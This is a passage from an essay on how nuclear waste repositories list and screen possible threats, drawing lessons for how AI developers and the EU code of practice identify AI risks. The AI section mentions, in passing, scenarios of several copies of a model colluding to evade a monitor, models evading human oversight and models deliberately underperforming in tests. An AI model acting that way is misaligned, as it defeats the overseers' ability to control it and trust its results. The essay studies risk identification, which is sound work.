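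In a passage of its rule that Stein quotes, the NRC defends prescribing intrusion scenarios, saying it is more useful to assess a repository's resilience than to speculate about the nature and probability of future intrusion. With an agreed scenario, the applicant and its critics can check the same calculation, and neither can win the argument by inventing a more comforting or more frightening future society. The EPA also left the NRC free to require further scenarios.

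This is a good argument for having a fixed test, but it doesn't justify any particular one. The National Academy's committee acknowledged that assumptions about future people would greatly affect whether Yucca Mountain could comply. The regulator's choice of scenario therefore needs as much scrutiny as the applicant's calculations. That scrutiny is easier when the regulator has to publish its reasons and answer comments, as the EPA did.

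### People who dig on purpose

None of these rules requires an applicant to consider people who knowingly break into a repository. The National Academy's committee considered deliberate intrusion, for good or bad purposes, and called it "presumptuous" to try to protect future societies from their own conscious activities. For WIPP, the EPA made occasional, accidental drilling for resources the most severe intrusion that DOE must consider, and said that the waste itself does not count as a resource. Seitz and colleagues report that the IAEA, the ICRP and the OECD agree that today's society cannot be expected to protect future societies from their own planned actions if those societies understand the consequences, whether or not the intruders mean well.

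The argument is convincing when applied to a society that decides, with full knowledge, to dig up spent fuel and use it. It is much less convincing when applied to a small group that takes the waste to harm others, because the victims did not consent. The committee had such people in mind when it listed hostile nations and subnational groups among the possible intruders.

It is also an argument about responsibility and implies nothing about probability. The committee thought deliberate intrusion at Yucca Mountain might be likely, because the waste could be valuable as an energy source. As with other entries that DOE screened out by regulation, the record does not establish how likely or harmful deliberate intrusion is.

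In practice it is hard to separate accidental from deliberate intrusion. HIDRA participants discussed when a crew that has hit something unusual should realise it and investigate. A crew that carries on out of curiosity intrudes by accident at first and then on purpose. The National Academy's committee treated drillers who recognise the waste but fail to repair the damage the same as drillers who never notice it. DOE's date of 200,000 years is the earliest time a crew could drill through a degraded package without noticing, so the test under the Yucca Mountain rule omits any earlier crew that notices the metal and keeps drilling.

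## How regulators and the public check the record

DOE could leave deliberate intrusion and many other human activities out of the WIPP assessment, but it had to list them and give a reason. The EPA's rule for WIPP, which the Department of Energy quotes in its 2019 screening record, requires every application to do three things:

- identify all the processes, events and combinations of them that may affect the repository within 10,000 years;
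- identify which of these the performance assessment includes;
- document why it leaves out the others.

An outsider can check the last two by comparing the list with the assessment, since every entry should either be in the model or have a stated reason for being left out. The first can't be checked this way, so the EPA has had to judge whether DOE searched well enough.

### The entry-by-entry review of 1998

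Before WIPP opened, EPA staff and contractors reviewed every entry on DOE's final list. EPA's *Technical Support Document for Section 194.32* (1998) reprints the roughly 1,200 entries that DOE started from and the 900 in its draft. One table gives DOE's decision on each of the nearly 240 final entries and a reference number for EPA's comment on it. Another table, which DOE prepared and EPA did not revise, shows how the performance assessment treats the entries DOE kept.

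The comments fill about 70 pages, less than a third of a page per entry, and the EPA often dealt with similar entries together. The agency concluded that DOE's screening was technically adequate, but it relied partly on information that DOE supplied after applying, which suggests that the reasons in the application were not always enough.

The reprinted lists also include some topics that this review could not cover. The Canadian list, for example, has entries for "Improper operation" and "Faulty buffer emplacement". DOE had removed such errors before screening, so the EPA had no entries on them to review.

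### Renewal every five years

Congress requires DOE to show every five years that WIPP still complies. According to EPA's *Criteria for the Certification and Recertification of the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (2022), the agency first certified the site in May 1998 and renewed the certification in 2006, 2010, 2017 and 2022. The latest renewal took three years. DOE applied in March 2019, sent the performance assessment that December, and then answered six letters of questions.

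The public can comment on a renewal, and in 2022 the EPA counted 11 substantial comments. But renewals do not go through formal rulemaking, and an earlier EPA notice, *Recertification Decisions*, says they are not subject to judicial review. Someone who finds a gap in the list can tell the EPA, but cannot ask a court to overturn the renewal if the agency is unconvinced.

DOE must also report changes at the site between renewals. Sandia has a written procedure for reassessing the list before each renewal and when the design, the waste or the evidence changes. Analysts look for new information that conflicts with the recorded reasons. DOE later counted 237 entries in the first application's list, one more than the figure given earlier. The list had 235 entries in 2004 and has had 245 in each application since 2009.

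In the 2019 reassessment, DOE left 161 of the 245 entries unchanged and updated 84 with new information. It changed its decision on four of those 84.

The entry on movement of waste containers is typical of the other 80. Salt flows slowly under pressure, so a heavy container can sink through it. New data showed that some future waste might be about three times as dense as DOE had first assumed. An older calculation suggested that such a container could sink by as much as 28 metres. DOE kept the entry out, replying that a stiff layer of rock would probably stop the container much sooner and that even 28 metres would matter little in such thick salt.

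Of the four entries whose decisions changed, only one was added to the model. Two stayed out, but for a different reason, as mentioned earlier. DOE removed the fourth, on damage to the barriers that close off filled panels, because it now builds these barriers from loose salt that should gradually become almost as tight as the surrounding rock.

### Radiolysis of brine

That entry concerns alpha particles from plutonium and americium. The particles split the water in brine and produce hydrogen, which raises the pressure in the sealed rooms. Above 8 megapascals, about 80 times atmospheric pressure, a borehole can bring up loose waste and, if there is enough brine, contaminated brine as well.

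The Canadian and British lists among DOE's original sources included radiolysis. DOE gave radiolysis in brine its own entry, W52, and screened it out for low consequence. DOE argued, citing a 1979 report, that radiolysis would produce little gas compared with rusting iron and with microbes feeding on the waste. The EPA's favourable conclusion in 1998 covered this entry along with the others.

In 2019 DOE compared the three sources of gas again, found that radiolysis would contribute on the same order of magnitude as the microbes, and added radiolysis to the model. The EPA found in 2022 that DOE had done this appropriately, but asked it to keep refining the numbers. The agency attributed the change to DOE's new plan to bury another six tonnes of surplus plutonium and to a drop in the expected amount of gas from microbes.

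The extra plutonium may be the less important of the two. DOE tracks the total activity of the long-lived alpha emitters it expects to bury. This was 3.44 million curies in the first application, 2.06 million in the 2014 one, and 3.30 million in 2019. The 2019 figure is 60% above the 2014 figure but still 4% below the original, at which DOE had considered radiolysis insignificant. The laboratory measurements of hydrogen production that DOE used in 2019 date from 1993. Total activity is only a rough guide, because the amount of gas also depends on how much of the waste gets wet. Even so, DOE might have reached the same conclusion much earlier if it had compared radiolysis with a lower estimate of microbial gas.

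DOE's reason for leaving out radiolysis therefore depended on its estimate for microbes, a separate entry. If the record had noted this, a lower estimate for microbes would have prompted analysts to look at radiolysis again.

### Whether four changes is a good sign

Four changed decisions out of 245 entries is less than 2%. DOE originally left out about 150 entries, so if the number was similar in 2019, DOE reversed fewer than one exclusion in 100. The low rate could mean that the screening was sound or that nobody challenged it very hard.

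There is a good case that it was sound, since many of the entries concern geological processes that are unlikely to look different after five more years of data. DOE brought back only one entry, after a change in the waste and the chemistry, and took out only one, after a change in the design.

However, DOE and its contractors were reassessing their own decisions, and the EPA concentrated on the topics that DOE had identified as changed. The EPA also noticed that several entries on natural processes lacked new information, such as underground data that industry had collected since 1996. In its later review of the replacement panels, the EPA said it expected this information to change few screening decisions, if any. That is probably right, but the agency reached this view before DOE had added the data to the entries.

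The EPA did challenge DOE on other matters. In its 2019 assessment, DOE assumed that 40% of abandoned boreholes would be plugged along their whole length, up from 4%, which reduced the calculated releases. It got the higher figure by counting only wells in a potash-mining district where the rules generally require such plugs. The EPA rejected this method because waivers were common there and a borehole at WIPP would probably qualify for one. It also found errors in a chemical database that made the calculated dissolved concentrations of some radioactive elements about ten times too low, and it told DOE not to use the 2019 assessment as a baseline without corrections.

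All these objections were about things already in the model. The EPA tests DOE's assumptions by running DOE's computer programs itself with different inputs, but an excluded entry usually has no input to change, so even a demanding regulator can leave most exclusions almost untested. A better test would be to have specialists who had not seen DOE's decisions judge a random sample of the excluded entries, and to compare their judgments with DOE's.

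### The two replacement panels

DOE lost some of its disposal space at WIPP when a radioactive release contaminated part of the site in 2014, and it had also been unable to fill an older panel. DOE calculated that it needed 1.7 panels to make up for the loss, and in March 2024 it asked to use two new ones. EPA (2025) explains in its response to public comments why the review took more than a year.

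DOE supported the request with an assessment of a 19-panel repository, the size it expects WIPP to reach. The EPA was partly responsible for this. In 2021 it had asked for information about the repository at closure, and it later acknowledged that it might not have made clear that this should supplement an analysis of the two new panels. The EPA tried to use the 19-panel results, along with DOE's attempt to adapt them to 12 panels, but decided they did not give it enough information. In November 2024 it asked for a separate 12-panel analysis, which DOE delivered in February 2025.

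The number of panels matters because drillers are more likely to hit a larger repository, while each borehole may bring up less if the waste is spread more thinly. The 19-panel assessment also included much more surplus plutonium and several changes to the models. One commenter objected that a change in how DOE modelled water flow in the Culebra rock layer would lower the calculated releases. The EPA had DOE leave that change out of the 12-panel analysis but does not say whether the comment was the reason.

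The EPA received 33 written comments through its public docket and one by email. Most concerned the 19-panel assessment, because that was the only one available for much of the comment period. The EPA extended the period to June 2025 so that people could respond to the new analysis, and approved the panels in July. It postponed its answers to comments that applied only to the other seven panels.

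### What commenters said was missing

Under the heading of features, events and processes, the EPA answered only the emailed comment, which asked how fracking and earthquakes might affect WIPP. The EPA replied that DOE already routinely evaluates seismic activity as one of its entries. It added that the largest recent earthquake near the site had a magnitude of 3.2 and struck 11 miles away, while the surface buildings can withstand a magnitude 5.5 earthquake directly at the site. Shaking is also weaker underground. Most human-caused earthquakes in the region come from wells that dispose of salty water, and hardly any come directly from fracking. The reply covers shaking thoroughly, and the existing entry made it easy to show that DOE had considered the subject.

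Other commenters came closer to naming a gap, but the EPA filed their comments under topics outside the scope of its decision. One said that the performance assessment should take more account of human error. The agency answered that only drilling could cause significant releases after closure, and that the state of New Mexico oversees WIPP's operations. But the calculations behind the claim about drilling leave out most errors in building and running the site, so they cannot show that such errors are harmless. Another commenter wanted the assessment to include wrongly loaded waste drums. The EPA treated this as an issue for the years of operation and pointed to its checks on DOE's controls. Those checks are a safeguard, but any wrongly loaded drum they miss will still be wrongly loaded after the repository closes.

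The EPA gave a better answer to a commenter who wanted more work on the Hartman scenario, in which brine from an oilfield reaches the waste. The agency had tested its view against a new incident in 2018, when brine came to the surface through a plugged hole more than 8 miles from the site boundary, possibly because of a nearby fracking well. It had asked DOE about the incident and received copies of reports and correspondence from the regulators and companies involved. It still considered the scenario highly unlikely to harm the repository.

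### What an audit can establish

The EPA mostly worked from DOE's own list. The UK's Environment Agency planned to use the NEA database when reviewing applicants, which would let it ask about anything other programmes had considered and an applicant had not. This check is limited because the lists share origins.

An auditor with a record like WIPP's can confirm that the applicant considered an entry and see what it decided and the reason it gave. Often the auditor can also judge whether the reason is sound. For example, DOE left out the gas that radiation produces from paper, plastic and rubber in the waste. It argued that each speck of plutonium would use up the material around it, so the gas yield would fall below 1% of its initial value within 100 years. The experiments behind that figure lasted at most 4.9 years. DOE may well be right, but anyone who reads the entry can see how far it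 extrapolated and ask for longer tests.

People can check the record only if they can get the evidence. Two commenters on the replacement panels complained that DOE had not made all its references public. The EPA said it had asked DOE to publish them, and offered to send documents on request unless they were copyrighted or contained confidential business information. Where a reason depends on a confidential document, the public has to trust the regulator's reading of it. Outside reviewers at AI companies are in a similar position to the regulator when they can see evidence the companies do not publish.

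An auditor cannot establish that the list is complete by checking its entries. To assess completeness, the auditor has to examine which sources the applicant used in its search, whom it consulted, and what it removed before screening began.

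## Failures and disputes that tested the procedure

DOE removed human error, among other subjects, from WIPP's list before screening, and in 2014 a packing error released radioactivity there. Disputes over copper canisters in Sweden and rainwater at Yucca Mountain tested the procedure differently, because analysts had already listed the processes involved.

### The drum at WIPP

On 14 February 2014, a waste drum burst at WIPP while nobody was underground. According to a Department of Energy fact sheet (2015), a technical team traced the release to that one drum, whose contents were chemically incompatible. The release contaminated 21 people at low levels. Tracy, Dustin and Ewing (2016), in *Reassess New Mexico's nuclear-waste repository*, put the highest dose at about that of a chest X-ray.

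Workers at Los Alamos National Laboratory had packed the drum with nitrate salts left over from purifying plutonium and added a wheat-based cat litter to soak up liquid. The salts and the litter reacted, and the heat forced off the lid. Someone at the laboratory had raised the incompatibility during packing, but investigators found no evidence that anyone had evaluated the litter technically. *Risks of geologic disposal of weapons plutonium* (Tracy, 2025) points out that the workers were adding absorbents because an earlier safety review had led to an instruction to do so.

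The Department of Energy (DOE) used one analysis for accidents during WIPP's operation and another, the performance assessment with its catalogue, for the period after closure. According to the first investigation report, DOE's *Radiological Release Event at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (2014), contractors working on the operating analysis had assessed more than 650 hazard scenarios and grouped them into about 150. They then chose seven accidents for detailed calculation, none of which could happen while the underground was empty. The list had once included 22 accidents, and the contractors had eliminated 15 without giving a justification.

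A revision of the main document mistakenly left out the hazard of a roof collapse in a room still in use. DOE's reviewers missed the change, and DOE approved the revision in August 2013, six months before the release. Investigators at first suspected the roof, so they studied how the contractors had treated this hazard, but the roof turned out to have nothing to do with the burst drum. The contractors had expressed the frequency of a roof fall in words. In 2008 they classed it as "anticipated" and counted on weekly inspections to make it "unlikely". In 2011 they classed it as "unlikely" from the start, because they assumed that the inspections would work. The investigators objected that this went against DOE's guidance. DOE had reasoned in much the same way when it removed operating errors from the post-closure catalogue.

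The operating analysis included a rapid fire inside a waste container, which is close to what happened. Before anyone knew the cause, the investigators thought the scenarios already analysed probably covered a release of this size. The contractors had therefore allowed for roughly enough damage, though nobody had foreseen this cause.

Filters limited the release, although the analysis had not counted them as a safeguard. An air monitor switched the exhaust to two stages of filters, and an operator who happened to be nearby opened a damper by hand to get the air flowing. Each stage had tested at 99.95% efficiency. If all the air had gone through both, the fraction escaping would have been:

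(1 − 0.9995)² = 2.5 × 10⁻⁷

That is one part in 4 million. The investigators' rough estimate was one part in 200, because air had leaked around the filters through two closed dampers. They estimated that the air underground held about 0.1 curies and that about 0.0005 curies got out. Tracy and colleagues say 100 millicuries (0.1 curies) reached the surface, but this figure matches the investigators' estimate for the air underground.

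The accident does not show that the post-closure assessment is wrong. DOE says such accidents do not harm WIPP's long-term performance, and Tracy and colleagues agree that they need not if DOE learns from them. If nobody disturbs the repository, the salt should close around the waste whatever is in the drums. The contents matter more if someone drills into the repository and brine reaches them, because the chemistry then determines how much plutonium dissolves. Carbon dioxide would make plutonium more soluble, so DOE has placed more than 31,000 tonnes of magnesium oxide among the waste to absorb it. DOE's calculations assume that no carbon dioxide remains.

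Tracy treats the cat litter as a warning about the magnesium oxide, since both materials were added for safety. The comparison is limited because DOE and the EPA have examined the magnesium oxide for decades, while nobody seems to have examined the litter. The accident is better evidence of the risk of unreviewed changes, which DOE's procedures were supposed to catch.

The Department of Energy has since stopped packing incompatible chemicals together. Its *Waste Isolation Pilot Plant Documented Safety Analysis* (2016) revised the fire scenarios using evidence from the drum and from an underground truck fire nine days earlier. It also included heat-producing reactions and cases where several containers are packed in violation of the rules.

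The accident had less effect on the post-closure catalogue, which stayed the same length. EPA stated in *2014 Radiological Event at the WIPP* that the site remained in compliance. But after visiting Sandia in December 2022, EPA staff concluded that the laboratory needed to strengthen its internal review of the work behind the performance assessment, according to EPA's *WIPP News*.

### Copper in water without oxygen

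SKB plans to seal Sweden's spent fuel in canisters about five metres high, with a copper shell 5 centimetres thick. For the shell to last a million years, it can lose no more than 50 nanometres a year on average. Oxygen trapped in the tunnels will corrode some copper at first, but chemical reactions and microbes should use up the oxygen fairly quickly. The dispute is about what happens to the copper after that.

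By standard chemistry, copper hardly reacts with pure water. The reaction would be:

2Cu + H₂O → Cu₂O + H₂

At room temperature, the reaction between copper and oxygen-free water needs an energy input of about 90 kilojoules per mole, so it stops once the hydrogen reaches a pressure of about 10⁻¹⁶ atmospheres, far too little to measure. In 1986 Gunnar Hultquist, a corrosion scientist at KTH, the technical university in Stockholm, reported measurable hydrogen from copper in oxygen-free water. He, Peter Szakálos and a colleague published further experiments in 2007. If the hydrogen came from corrosion, some reaction was going much further than the standard data allow, and canisters might fail early. The hydrogen could also have come from the equipment or already been in the metal. A review for Canada's nuclear waste organisation, NWMO (2016), still recommended work to identify the source.

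An appendix to a 2001 SKB report had already modelled general corrosion without oxygen, and when the company checked against the eight project lists in 2004, it added no entries for the canister. But an entry for corrosion is broad enough to cover both SKB's account of the chemistry and its critics', so comparing lists could not have exposed the disagreement.

In January 2018 the Land and Environmental Court in Nacka gave the Swedish government its opinion on the repository. It accepted the site and what SKB had shown about the rock and clay, but not yet the case for the canisters. Critics at the university quote its conditions in a later submission, KTH (2019). The court wanted evidence that the repository would meet the requirements of the Environmental Code despite uncertainty about five things:

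- corrosion by oxygen-free water;
- pitting caused by sulphide;
- stress corrosion cracking caused by sulphide;
- hydrogen embrittlement, in which hydrogen makes the metal brittle;
- the effect of radiation on these processes.

The nuclear regulator, which had reviewed the same application under another law, recommended approval on the same day. Two competent reviewers can disagree about whether the same evidence is good enough.

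SKB's *Further documentation will provide clearer answers regarding the copper canister* quotes Allan Hedin, a safety analyst at the company, as saying that the court's issues "are not new" and reports that SKB had worked on them for several years. This would answer a charge that SKB had overlooked the issues, but the court's complaint was that the evidence was still inadequate after those years of work. SKB maintained that corrosion would not damage the canisters enough to affect long-term safety. In 2019 it published a technical report on all five issues.

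The company also compiled results from experiments in real rock. *Corrosion of copper in repository-like field tests* (Johansson 2019) covers four experiments at SKB's underground laboratory at Äspö and refers to another at Grimsel in Switzerland. One of the Swedish tests used full-size canisters, but it represents only the early phase of a repository. At 50 nanometres a year, copper would lose one micrometre in 20 years, and oxygen trapped at the start may already have corroded the surface. Such tests could reveal much faster corrosion, but they cannot easily confirm that it is slow enough.

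The Swedish government approved the repository in January 2022, although some questions about the chemistry remained open. SKB began construction at Forsmark in January 2025. It needs the regulator's permission for each new step, such as starting operation, and must base each request on an updated safety analysis.

### Bomb-test chlorine in Yucca Mountain

Nuclear weapons tests, mostly in the 1950s, put large amounts of the radioactive isotope chlorine-36 into the atmosphere, and rain carried it into the ground. Before the tests, chlorine-36 made up about 500 parts in 10¹⁵ of the chlorine in rainwater at Yucca Mountain. Scientists at Los Alamos treated ratios above 1,250 parts in 10¹⁵ as a sign of water that had fallen since the tests. *Chlorine-36 Validation Study at Yucca Mountain, Nevada* reports that they found such ratios in rock 200 to 300 metres below the surface. Some water must therefore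 have moved down at 4 to 6 metres a year or more.

This was serious because the repository was meant to contain its waste for at least 10,000 years. Carl Johnson, a hydrologist working for Nevada, explained in the Las Vegas Sun's 1996 news report *Tainted rocks found* that a travel time below 1,000 years could disqualify the site under DOE's own guidelines. He was not surprised by the findings, because DOE scientists had already detected chlorine-36 and tritium, another product of the tests, below the proposed repository in 1987.

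DOE asked the US Geological Survey to check the results independently. According to the Yucca Mountain Project, the samples came from 50 new boreholes across two zones where earlier samples had shown high ratios. The Survey worked with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and could not reproduce the high values at one of the faults. One set of samples gave ratios of only 226 to 717. But Los Alamos analysed new samples from a nearby alcove and found ratios comparable to its earlier results of up to several thousand.

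Differences in sample preparation may explain part of the conflict. Laboratories crush the rock and wash out the chloride, but harsher crushing can release old chloride from inside the rock, which dilutes the signal from recent water. Roback, Jones and colleagues (2002) investigated this problem in *Effects of Sample Processing on Chlorine-36/Chlorine Ratios in Unsaturated Crystalline Rocks*. Tritium measurements, a separate check, indicated modern water in some faulted areas, though the Survey and Los Alamos set different thresholds for what counted as modern.

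A team at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, then collected new data to investigate the conflict, as described in *Bomb-Pulse Chlorine-36 at the Proposed Yucca Mountain Repository Horizon*. Rock from one fault gave a ratio that suggested small amounts of water from the bomb-test era, while rock from four other places in the tunnel did not. The combined evidence favours some fast flow along faults but does not support every high value that Los Alamos reported.

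DOE listed flow through fractures in its catalogue and kept it in the assessment, but modellers still had to decide where water could move quickly. Campbell, Wolfsberg and colleagues (2003), in *Chlorine-36 data at Yucca Mountain*, tested several explanations statistically. The data generally supported a model in which water reaches the tunnel within 50 years only where a fault cuts through the Paintbrush tuff, a layer of volcanic rock above the tunnel. Elsewhere water seeps slowly through the pores of that layer, and the water at tunnel depth is older where the layer is thicker.

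The dose also depends on how much water takes the fast route, and chlorine-36 provides little information about that. DOE officials answered the concern differently, arguing while the university was still working that the repository's design would compensate for water from the surface, according to Las Vegas Sun's *UNLV scientists asked to study Yucca radioactivity*. That may be true, but this argument makes the safety case rely more on engineered barriers and less on the rock.

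### Never listed, badly handled or out of bounds

DOE had excluded errors like the packing error at WIPP from its post-closure catalogue and left them to the people running the site, whose own safety analysis had begun to assume that some of the rules would work. Someone needed to check that each analysis properly covered what the other excluded. Adding more geological processes to the catalogue would have made no difference.

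Fast water flow at Yucca Mountain was on the list, but modellers had to reconsider it after measuring it. Radiolysis at WIPP, covered in the previous section, was also listed, and DOE dropped it for a reason that later stopped being true. Copper corrosion belongs with these cases only provisionally, because nobody has established that SKB modelled it wrongly. New measurements and independent reviews are the main ways to find errors of this kind.

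None of these cases clearly involves a major process that nobody had listed. This is encouraging, but people usually discover such an omission only when it causes trouble or someone happens to think of it, and a slow failure underground might go unnoticed for thousands of years.

The closest example concerns the theft of plutonium from WIPP. Tracy argues that earlier studies assumed thieves would have to excavate large amounts of rock, which would be slow and easy to spot. The studies overlooked two common industrial techniques, dissolving salt with water and metals with a reactive fluid. With these, someone might extract plutonium in days through a borehole tens of centimetres wide. The licensing rules exclude deliberate intrusion, so DOE's assessment did not have to examine how it might happen, and this limit on its scope also hid the omission.

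### Models that nobody can validate

Some critics object to the idea of validating a model of the distant future. In *Ground-Water Models Cannot Be Validated* (1992), the American hydrologists Leonard Konikow and John Bredehoeft argued that a groundwater model is a scientific hypothesis, which tests can refute but never prove. One of their examples was the bedded salt of New Mexico, the kind of rock that surrounds WIPP.

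In *Science* in 1994, Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz extended the argument to models of natural systems in general. Such systems are open, so influences that the modellers left out can always enter. Several models can also fit the same measurements. For example, a model that overestimates both rainfall and evaporation may match today's water flow and then fail when the climate changes. Oreskes and her colleagues accepted that agreement with observations supports a model, but only partially.

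Rodney Ewing, one of Tracy's co-authors in 2016, makes a more practical argument in Stanford News' *Buried nuclear waste risky, say Stanford experts*. He says the accidents in WIPP's first 15 years show how hard it is to predict 10,000 years. The inference is weak for geology, because a truck fire is little evidence of how salt will behave after closure. It is stronger for anything that depends on people, such as drilling. DOE's 1996 assessment assumed 46.8 boreholes per square kilometre over 10,000 years. According to Tracy, using only the last ten years of drilling would give a figure 15 times higher, or about 700. He argues that neither ten years nor a century is a sound basis for a forecast, and doesn't claim that ten years is better.

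DOE analysts have replied that a higher drilling rate still leaves a large margin below the legal limits. The EPA's figures for 12 panels support them at the latest official rate. But the rate needed to produce 700 boreholes would be more than four times as high, enough to use up the margin if releases rose in proportion. Nobody expects an oil boom to last 10,000 years, and releases may not stay proportional to drilling over so large an increase. Even so, the reply depends on a range of future drilling rates, which the critics say nobody can predict.

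Practitioners also answer more generally that they aim for the "reasonable expectation" of safety that the Yucca Mountain rule requires, not a prediction of the future. Galson and colleagues describe similar wording in DOE's screening at WIPP, where DOE dropped an entry as insignificant if it could reasonably expect the overall pattern of releases to stay much the same. Practitioners thus concede most of what Oreskes and her co-authors argued but deny that a licence requires more. Their position is sensible because the waste already exists, and keeping it at the surface would also require assumptions about the future.

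An expectation is more reasonable if analysts have tested it against observations that could have overturned it. The chlorine-36 work was such a test, because it could have shown that water moved quickly throughout the mountain. It did show that some explanations of the flow fitted better than others. But bomb-test chlorine records only about 50 years of water movement, and the copper experiments are even shorter.

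No deep repository has been closed for as long as the period its safety assessment covers. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *WIPP Lessons for State and Local Officials* describes WIPP as the only deep repository in operation. WIPP has received waste since 1999, and workers can still go underground to inspect and repair it. The 10,000-year period covered by its performance assessment begins only after disposal ends.

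## How AI threats are listed and reviewed now

WIPP's rule requires DOE to list everything that may affect the repository and give a reason for each omission. AI developers work under no rule quite like it, though a European code of practice comes closest. Developers' own frameworks, methods borrowed from safety engineering and a few outside reviewers supply other parts of such a record. These sources differ most in whether an outsider could notice a missing threat.

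### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act puts special duties on companies that offer the most capable general-purpose AI models, and a voluntary code sets out one way to meet them. Following the code is not conclusive evidence that a company has complied with the Act, according to the *Code of Practice Explorer*, the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the code. A grace period before enforcement ended on 2 August 2026, according to GPAI Safeguards, a compliance website. For models released before August 2025, companies have until August 2027 to comply, according to the institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

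The relevant part of the code is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The chairs who led the drafting assumed that it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. A company that signs agrees to identify risks in five steps:

1. Compile a list of risks that the model might create, starting from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole.
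2. Analyse the nature and sources of each risk.
3. Decide which risks are "systemic", meaning that they are specific to the most capable models, significant for the EU market and able to spread at scale.
4. Add four risks whatever the result: attacks or accidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.
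5. Develop scenarios for every risk on the resulting list.

For the second step, the chapter lists 37 possible sources of risk: 14 capabilities (such as evading human oversight), 10 tendencies (such as "colluding" with other AI systems) and 13 other factors (such as weak infrastructure security). A developer can use this as a short master list. Its entries are about as general as the NEA's, and the chapter describes the list as non-exhaustive.

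In the earlier example, several copies of a model cooperate to evade a monitor. A developer following the code will find both parts of this threat among the 37 sources, but it does not have to record what it concluded about them. Before releasing a model, the developer sends a report to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these companies. The report must describe how the developer searched for risks and justify its account of the ones it found, but the chapter does not require the developer to name the candidates it discarded or explain why it discarded them.

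The developer must also keep track of its "key decisions", but it need not compile them until the AI Office asks. An official who had thought of the threat could therefore ask how the developer had handled it. The public would learn much less, because developers have to publish only a summary, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce the risks. They may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

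The four compulsory risks make a developer unlikely to ignore a whole subject, but they are so broad that a specific omission is hard to notice. For example, a developer could write at length about loss of control without considering cooperation between copies of a model.

The code is also vague about scenarios. It requires them to be "appropriate", including in number and level of detail. Finland's regulator prescribes three kinds of scenario and names some of the events they must include. The code's looser wording suits a technology that changes every few months, but if a developer wrote only one scenario for each risk, the AI Office would have to argue that one was not enough.

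The code is stronger than the WIPP record in one respect. A developer must state the foreseeable conditions under which its case for accepting the risks would no longer hold, and must update its report if one of them occurs. DOE's entry on radiolysis had no such condition. With a few exceptions, the developer must also send an update for its most capable models at least every six months, with a log of what changed. But the stated conditions apply to the overall argument that the risks are acceptable, so a discarded candidate would have no condition of its own.

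Somebody also has to keep the code's lists up to date. The chairs recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, and emergency updates in rare cases. They warned that nobody at the AI Office had the job of scanning the frontier of AI development, because staff constantly had urgent deadlines to meet. The NEA released the 2024 version of its international list 18 years after the last major addition of project lists. Rock changes slowly enough for that gap, but a list of AI threats could be out of date within a year.

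### Outside testing under the code

After release, developers must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including its most capable version, the version with the fewest safeguards, and its written reasoning where available. Evaluators are independent if they do not depend on the developer financially, operationally or for management. Developers do not have to give this access if they can show that the model is at least as safe as one already assessed.

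The European Commission also bars developers from retaliating against these evaluators if they follow the rules. Developers may not delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because publishing the findings would materially increase the risk. The developer's report to the AI Office must include any available reports from the outside evaluators who tested the model for it. If there were none, the developer has to explain why.

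These rules give outsiders good access to the model but little to the developer's reasoning about what to test. Access is organised around the risks the developer has identified, so evaluators may find exclusions as hard to test as the EPA did at WIPP. The rules partly make up for this by requiring developers' evaluations to include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, which could reveal a threat that nobody had listed.

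### A public repository of risks

A team based at MIT maintains a much longer list. For *The AI Risk Repository* (2024), Slattery, Saeri and colleagues searched the literature and consulted experts to find existing classifications of AI risk, then extracted the individual risks from each. The first version had 777 risks from 43 documents, and an update in 2025 raised the total to more than 1,600. The team sorted the risks by cause and by subject. The causal categories cover whether a human or an AI system is responsible, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it arises before or after deployment. The subject categories are seven domains, such as misinformation and malicious use.

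The repository resembles the Swedish compilation of 1993 and has similar weaknesses. Its total includes overlapping entries, and the classifications it draws on are not independent, since their authors read one another's work.

The repository differs from a FEP catalogue mainly in what its entries describe. Most FEP entries describe parts of a system or things that happen to it, such as a canister or corrosion, and analysts combine them to work out what harm might follow. Many of the repository's entries are already harms, such as discrimination or loss of privacy, so they contain less information about how the harm arises. The repository also has no screening decisions, because it does not describe any particular AI system. A developer could use it as a master list by linking the threats it has identified to the repository's entries and explaining the gaps, as SKB did with the NEA database.

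### What developers track

The largest developers publish frameworks that name the dangerous capabilities they watch for and the precautions each would trigger. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) sets several of them beside the European code. The versions in force in autumn 2025 had short lists:

| Developer | Main categories tracked in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; automation of AI research |
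| OpenAI | biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself |
| Google DeepMind | chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automation of AI research; models that might undermine human control |

OpenAI's version came closest to publishing criteria for screening. To be tracked, a capability had to create a risk of severe harm that was plausible, measurable, new compared with what people could already do, and either sudden or irreversible. OpenAI kept a second list of subjects that did not yet meet these criteria but deserved research, including models that deliberately underperform in tests. It also explained that it had stopped tracking persuasion, a category in its first framework, because other policies, such as its rules for users, would cover it.

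A reader could therefore dispute OpenAI's decision on persuasion, just as a critic of DOE could look up an excluded entry. But the reasons applied to whole categories, so a reader could not tell from them whether OpenAI had considered a particular way of evading a monitor. Measurability is also a questionable test for exclusion. DOE at least had to argue that an event it could not quantify was improbable or unimportant, whereas a dangerous capability may be hard to measure because nobody has worked out how to test for it. The second list reduces this problem, as long as the subjects on it get real attention.

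### Safety cases and risk models

Some developers and researchers prefer to write a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe for a given use. The case begins with a claim, such as "this model cannot help anyone carry out a serious cyberattack", and breaks it into smaller claims that tests can support. To support one of these, the developer might show that the model fails a set of hacking tasks.

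Touzet and colleagues found that published AI scenarios are not comprehensive, and they argue that safety cases cannot fill the gap. The writer of a safety case looks for the minimum evidence needed to make the claim credible, not for every way harm might occur. The writer may also replace an untestable claim with a related testable one, and the argument then omits the path to harm. A persuasive case may even discourage people from looking for failures it does not cover.

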